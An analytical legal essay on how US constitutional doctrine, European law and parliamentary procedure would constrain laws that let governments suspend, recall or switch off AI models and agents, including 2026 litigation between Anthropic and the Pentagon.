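A president may argue that a law on military AI interferes with the command of the armed forces. Courts usually start with Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952). Jackson wrote that presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it, and weakest when the president defies a statute. If a law ended an agency's permission to use an AI agent on day 180 and the president kept the agent running, the president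 could win only by showing that Congress had no power to set the limit.

Most limits on a whole programme would be difficult to challenge on constitutional grounds. The Constitution lets Congress fund the armed forces and make rules for them. O'Keefe notes that early Congresses set exact troop numbers and daily rations, and that the Posse Comitatus Act bars regular forces from domestic law enforcement without express authority. In Little v. Barreme (1804), the Supreme Court held a navy captain liable for seizing a ship on the president's instructions, which the statute did not allow.

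The president has a better argument against a law that stops a particular operation. Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote in 1866 that Congress could not interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". An order to switch off the cyber agent halfway through an attack comes close to such interference. Presidents sometimes win even when they defy a statute. In Zivotofsky v. Kerry (2015), the Court let the president ignore a law allowing Americans born in Jerusalem to have Israel recorded as their birthplace, because only the president can recognise foreign states.

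A duty only to report is less open to constitutional challenge than a duty to report and wait, because it leaves the president in control of the operation. In May 2014 President Obama exchanged five Taliban prisoners at Guantánamo for a captured American soldier without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that a statute required. His administration argued that waiting would have endangered the soldier. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, concluded that the Pentagon had broken the law, but this did not undo the exchange.

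A statute could reduce the risk by limiting which autonomous weapons the forces may have and how long a programme can spend money, while leaving targets and timing to commanders. It could also allow a few days' use against a sudden attack before the normal limits apply. The statute would then usually not need to require the shutdown of a particular agent during an operation, though Congress would have less control if an operation went wrong.

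Members of Congress may also struggle to enforce even a valid law. In Raines v. Byrd (1997), six members challenged a statute that expressly allowed them to sue, but the Supreme Court held that a loss of power shared by all of Congress was not a personal injury, so they could not sue. Being denied information might count as a personal injury. In 2020 a federal appeals court allowed members to sue for documents that a statute entitled them to request, although the Supreme Court vacated that ruling after the members dropped the case. A notification law could therefore give each committee member a personal right to the notice. Courts might still reject a suit based on that right, but it would have a better chance than one based on a general right to sue over an unlawful operation.

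### How much power Congress can hand over

Congress can't give away its power to make laws, but it can let officials decide how to apply them if it supplies an "intelligible principle". In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a group challenged the charges that telephone companies pay to support services in poor and rural areas, arguing that the statute needed a numerical limit on them. The Court disagreed by six votes to three, because Congress had specified what the agency should fund and allowed it to collect only enough to do so. The Harvard Law Review's comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) notes that the Court has struck down statutes for delegating too much power only twice, both times in 1935.

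The FRONTIER Act would probably pass this test, because its emergency orders have a stated purpose, numerical thresholds of harm, a list of causes and a time limit. But the U.S. Supreme Court requires more guidance when a power can affect the whole economy. The Yale Journal on Regulation's blog Notice & Comment observes that all three main opinions in the case stress this need for proportion. Thousands of businesses may depend on one model, and the bill's loose definition of "imminent" gives the Commerce Secretary wide discretion. Congress could supply more guidance by tightening that definition and telling the Secretary to weigh the harm a suspension would cause.

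Officials also need a statute that clearly grants the power they use. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not let the president impose tariffs. The Act lets the president "regulate" imports in an emergency but does not mention tariffs or duties. Chief Justice John Roberts also wrote that Congress must clearly authorise a power of such importance, even in an emergency law. Two other justices joined that part of his opinion, while the other three in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough.

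An administration that used the same Act to halt an AI model would have a better textual argument than it had for tariffs, because the Act lists powers to block and prohibit transactions. But those powers cover only property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The Act also protects the exchange of informational materials, which helped TikTok block one of President Trump's orders against it in 2020. The U.S. House bill avoids these disputes by expressly allowing the Secretary to suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model.

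### Who can hold the power to stop

The president must nominate the most senior officials and the Senate must confirm them. Congress can let a department head appoint a lower-ranking officer, but a more senior official must direct that officer's work. In United States v. Arthrex (2021), the Supreme Court found that patent judges appointed by the Commerce Secretary had too much power because no superior could review their decisions.

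Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security without a Senate vote. The bill therefore leaves emergency orders to the Secretary, who must consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need their agreement. This protects the orders from an Arthrex challenge, but it gives the final decision to a politician rather than a specialist. The Under Secretary would still write regulations and license the outside assessors. The Secretary's general authority over the department may be enough supervision of that work, but an express power to reverse the Under Secretary's decisions would remove the doubt.

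The outside assessors are private organisations, so they must stay under the department's control. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in 2025 that a private body can make recommendations if a government agency has the final say. An assessor that refers a danger to the Secretary only makes a recommendation. A law that let the assessor block a release with no appeal to an official would be much easier to challenge.

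If Congress wants somebody outside the intelligence agency to control the cyber agent's credentials, that person can't work for Congress. In Bowsher v. Synar (1986), the Court struck down a law that let the Comptroller General, whom only Congress can remove, decide on budget cuts that the president had to carry out. An official in another executive department could hold the credentials, and the law could require that the computer send the oversight committee a record of every renewal.

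### Hearings after a suspension

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive people or companies of property without due process. Officials normally have to give notice and a hearing first, but in an emergency the hearing can come afterwards. In FDIC v. Mallen (1988), regulators suspended James Mallen, a bank president, because he was under indictment. The law allowed up to 90 days between his request for a hearing and the final decision. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, citing the need to protect depositors and an independent grand jury's earlier finding of probable cause.

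The FRONTIER Act's timetable is faster, since the Secretary must hold a hearing and decide within 30 days of the company's application. But a provisional order needs no finding by anyone outside the department. The timetable also looks more vulnerable in light of Barry v. Barchi (1979). New York had suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after his horse failed a drug test. The Court accepted the immediate suspension but objected that the law did not ensure a prompt decision before the 15 days ran out. Under the Act, a company that applied on day 10 of a 45-day order might wait until day 40 for a decision.

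The U.S. House of Representatives bill bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. If the provisional order lapses and no final order follows, no court can ever review its factual basis, even though a company could lose six weeks' sales. A manager who wilfully broke the provisional order could also face prison. In United States v. Mendoza-Lopez (1987), the Supreme Court required some meaningful review of an administrative decision before it could play a critical part in a criminal conviction.

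The government would argue that Congress has only delayed review for a short time. Judges often let an agency finish its own procedure first, and early lawsuits could force officials to defend secret evidence while they were still testing the model. These are good reasons to delay full review for a week or two, but they don't justify denying a company review altogether when the Secretary lets the order lapse.

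The bill still lets courts hear a claim that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. A claim that the Secretary suspended a model to punish its developer for criticism doesn't clearly fit this exception, because the company would be challenging the Secretary's motive, not the statute. The Supreme Court said in Webster v. Doe (1988) that Congress must be very clear if it wants to stop courts from hearing constitutional claims. Judges might therefore read the exception broadly, but a company shouldn't have to depend on that.

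Congress could solve most of these problems by allowing any constitutional claim to be filed immediately and letting a federal judge review the evidence from day 14. The model would stay suspended in the meantime unless the judge ordered otherwise. The judge could also rule after an order had lapsed. The U.S. Supreme Court already allows this for some short-lived measures. In 2025 it ruled on a telephone charge that had lasted only three months, because the same dispute was likely to recur.

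### The 2026 rulings on Anthropic

Two courts considered these rights in 2026, after the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. The company refused to permit their use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

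In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of its three actions against the company. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had shown no urgency that excused it from letting the company respond first. Three days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply its models.

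A month later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld an exclusion of Anthropic that the Pentagon had ordered under a different statute. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that two of the three judges thought Anthropic had received due process, because the Pentagon promptly explained the exclusion and let the company respond. They also found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's views on AI policy. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress wrote the statute for threats such as foreign sabotage.

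The rulings are less contradictory than they look. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the statute at issue in the California case requires a risk from an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California was also considering a much wider ban. But the courts did disagree about the facts, as the district court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, whereas the appeals court thought the company could enforce it through the model's training.

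Both cases concern the government as a customer, which can normally choose its suppliers. An order that bars a company from selling to anyone takes away more, so it should need at least as much process. If the Secretary skipped the usual warning under section 8, an honest written explanation could satisfy either court. A claim of urgency would be less convincing if officials then acted as though they had time, as in Anthropic's case, where the Pentagon declared an urgent national security interest but allowed 180 days to remove the products.

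### Publishing weights

A company that wants to publish a model's weights could argue that an order to wait is a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens. American courts rarely accept prior restraints, but they have not settled whether weights are speech. An appeals court held in Junger v. Daley (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read in that way, although researchers do publish them to share results.

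Courts would probably treat model weights as partly speech and partly machinery. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld a ban on posting it, because the ban was aimed at what the program did. A law that delays the release of weights because the model can carry out a cyberattack could survive for the same reason. The law would be harder to defend if officials objected to information the model might give, such as instructions for making a weapon.

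If a court did treat the delay as censorship, the government would have to meet the conditions of Freedman v. Maryland (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a censorship board and set no deadline for a court ruling. The Supreme Court held that a censor must act within a short fixed period, go to court to stop the film, and bear the burden of proof. It also required the court hearing the case to decide promptly. In 1971 the Supreme Court interpreted a customs law on obscene imports as giving officials 14 days to begin a case and the courts another 60 to finish it.

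A 30-day wait comes close to meeting those conditions if it ends in release unless the government persuades a judge to block it. A 90-day wait before releasing weights may be too long, so a safer law would require officials to go to court within 14 days of receiving the company's notice. Section 8 would be hard to defend under Freedman because it keeps the company out of court while the provisional order is in force.

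National security doesn't remove the problem. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after others had published similar information. The government could have the same difficulty restricting an AI model once a foreign laboratory had published comparable weights.

### Trade secrets and the cost of a recall

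Notification laws can make companies reveal information that is valuable only while secret. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), Monsanto, a pesticide maker, objected to the government using and disclosing its safety data. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to pay if it takes them. Monsanto's claim depended on the law in force when it submitted the data. It could claim for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when a statute guaranteed confidentiality, but not for data submitted after Congress warned companies about disclosure.

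An AI law should therefore specify, before companies hand anything over, which facts officials will publish. The U.S. House bill exempts outside assessors' reports from freedom-of-information requests. If Congress later decided to publish reports it had already received, developers would have a claim like Monsanto's. Giving the reports to a committee in confidence would carry less risk.

Companies can reply that nobody should have to give up trade secrets to sell ordinary software. The Court gave this argument some support in Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), when it described permission to sell pesticides as a benefit the government could attach conditions to, but said permission to sell raisins was not such a benefit. A frontier model that can help to make weapons looks more like the pesticides, while a model that draws birthday cards looks more like the raisins, which is another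 reason to keep the law's coverage narrow.

Requiring public reports also compels companies to speak. Judges usually accept duties to state plain facts about a product, but in 2024 an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social-media companies to report on how they handled hate speech and disinformation. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a law requiring summaries of training data, arguing that the state was taking its trade secrets and compelling speech. A requirement to give a regulator the dates and events of an incident is easier to defend than a requirement that a company publish its opinion of how dangerous its model is.

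The government probably wouldn't have to compensate a company for a short suspension. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking of the owners' land. But an order to delete a model's weights would destroy the property permanently. The government could rely on Miller v. Schoene (1928), in which Virginia did not have to pay the full value of cedar trees it ordered an owner to cut down because they spread disease to apple orchards. The government would need strong proof, though, that disabling or repairing the model could not remove the danger.

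### State laws and the federal override

States can require notice from AI developers unless federal law prevents them. In National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farmers were in other states. California can similarly require a company to report incidents as a condition of doing business there. But California cannot regulate a federal intelligence agency's cyber agent, because states have no power over federal operations.

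A state recall is riskier. If California ordered a company to withdraw a model and the company could not separate Californian users from the rest, the order would shut the model down nationwide. The company could argue that this burdens interstate trade too heavily. A state law would be safer if it covered only users and servers in the state and let the company keep serving everyone else. The question is mostly theoretical for now, since Perez finds that no state AI law gives anybody the power to halt a running system.

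In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't override a state law by itself, but Congress can. Section 9 of the U.S. House bill, as introduced, would override state rules for developers on disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The auditing clause also covers state rules that require approval before a release. States could still apply general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and set rules for their own agencies.

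Section 9 doesn't mention emergency shutdown or recall, and the clause that makes section 8 the only route for an emergency order binds only federal officials. Read literally, the bill could cancel California's incident-reporting requirement but allow the state to create a shutdown power. Companies would argue that state orders conflict with the federal scheme, and a court might agree. Section 9 also bars states from imposing "new" obligations, which could be read to preserve duties already in force, although the sponsors meant to displace them. Congress should settle both points in the text.

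In Murphy v. NCAA (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures, and it struck down a federal law that forbade states to legalise sports betting. The FRONTIER Act should survive a similar challenge because it gives developers federal duties and, in effect, a right to be free of conflicting state duties. A law that suspended state AI rules without replacing them with federal ones would be more vulnerable. Representative Trahan's plan to override only less protective state laws avoids that problem.

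### Parliaments and European courts

Most of the American rules about votes do not apply where the government depends on parliament's confidence. In Britain, either house can annul many kinds of regulation within 40 days. In Australia, either house can disallow most regulations, and a regulation lapses automatically if the house doesn't deal with a member's disallowance motion within 15 sitting days. Both procedures would be unlawful in the United States, as would the European Parliament's right to object to, and so block, a change to the AI Act's computing threshold.

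A legislature's powers to overturn executive decisions are often weaker in practice because the government usually controls the majority. The House of Commons last annulled a regulation in 1979. A prime minister can also make a vote on a secret cyber agent a matter of confidence, so members who dislike the agent have to risk an election to stop it. Australia's Senate uses its power more often because the government seldom has a majority there. A law on military AI should therefore let a minority of members force a debate, or give the decision to a chamber that the government doesn't control.

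British ministers could not object, as an American president might, that such a statute intrudes on the powers of a commander in chief. They command the forces under the royal prerogative, and the House of Lords held in the De Keyser's Royal Hotel case (1920) that a statute overrides the prerogative where both cover the same subject. Parliament could set an expiry date on an AI agent's permission or require ministers to stop the agent at once, and the courts could not strike the statute down.

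Companies have more protection under European Union law. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property and the freedom to run a business, and any limit on them must be proportionate. This means the authority imposing the limit has to show that it can achieve its aim, that no milder measure would, and that the harm to the company is not excessive. If disabling a model's hacking functions would remove the danger, the European Commission could not justify recalling the whole model. An expiry date makes an order easier to defend because the authority has to recheck whether it still needs the restriction.

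Officials don't have to wait for certainty. In Pfizer Animal Health v. Council (2002), a European court upheld a ban on adding an antibiotic to animal feed although scientists had not proved that the practice made human infections harder to treat. The authorities could act on incomplete evidence if they had assessed the risk as thoroughly as possible and it was more than hypothetical. A repeatable test showing that an AI model can break into a hospital network might therefore be enough evidence to act, even if no such attack had occurred.

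European law is stricter about denying companies access to a court. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice ruled for Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen because the United Nations had listed him as a supporter of terrorism. The court accepted that officials could freeze his assets without warning, but said they had to give him their reasons afterwards and let a judge review those reasons. It annulled the freeze but left it in place for up to three months so that officials could correct the procedure. A court could likewise annul an AI recall that was justified but badly explained, while keeping the model out of service until the authority had written down its reasons.
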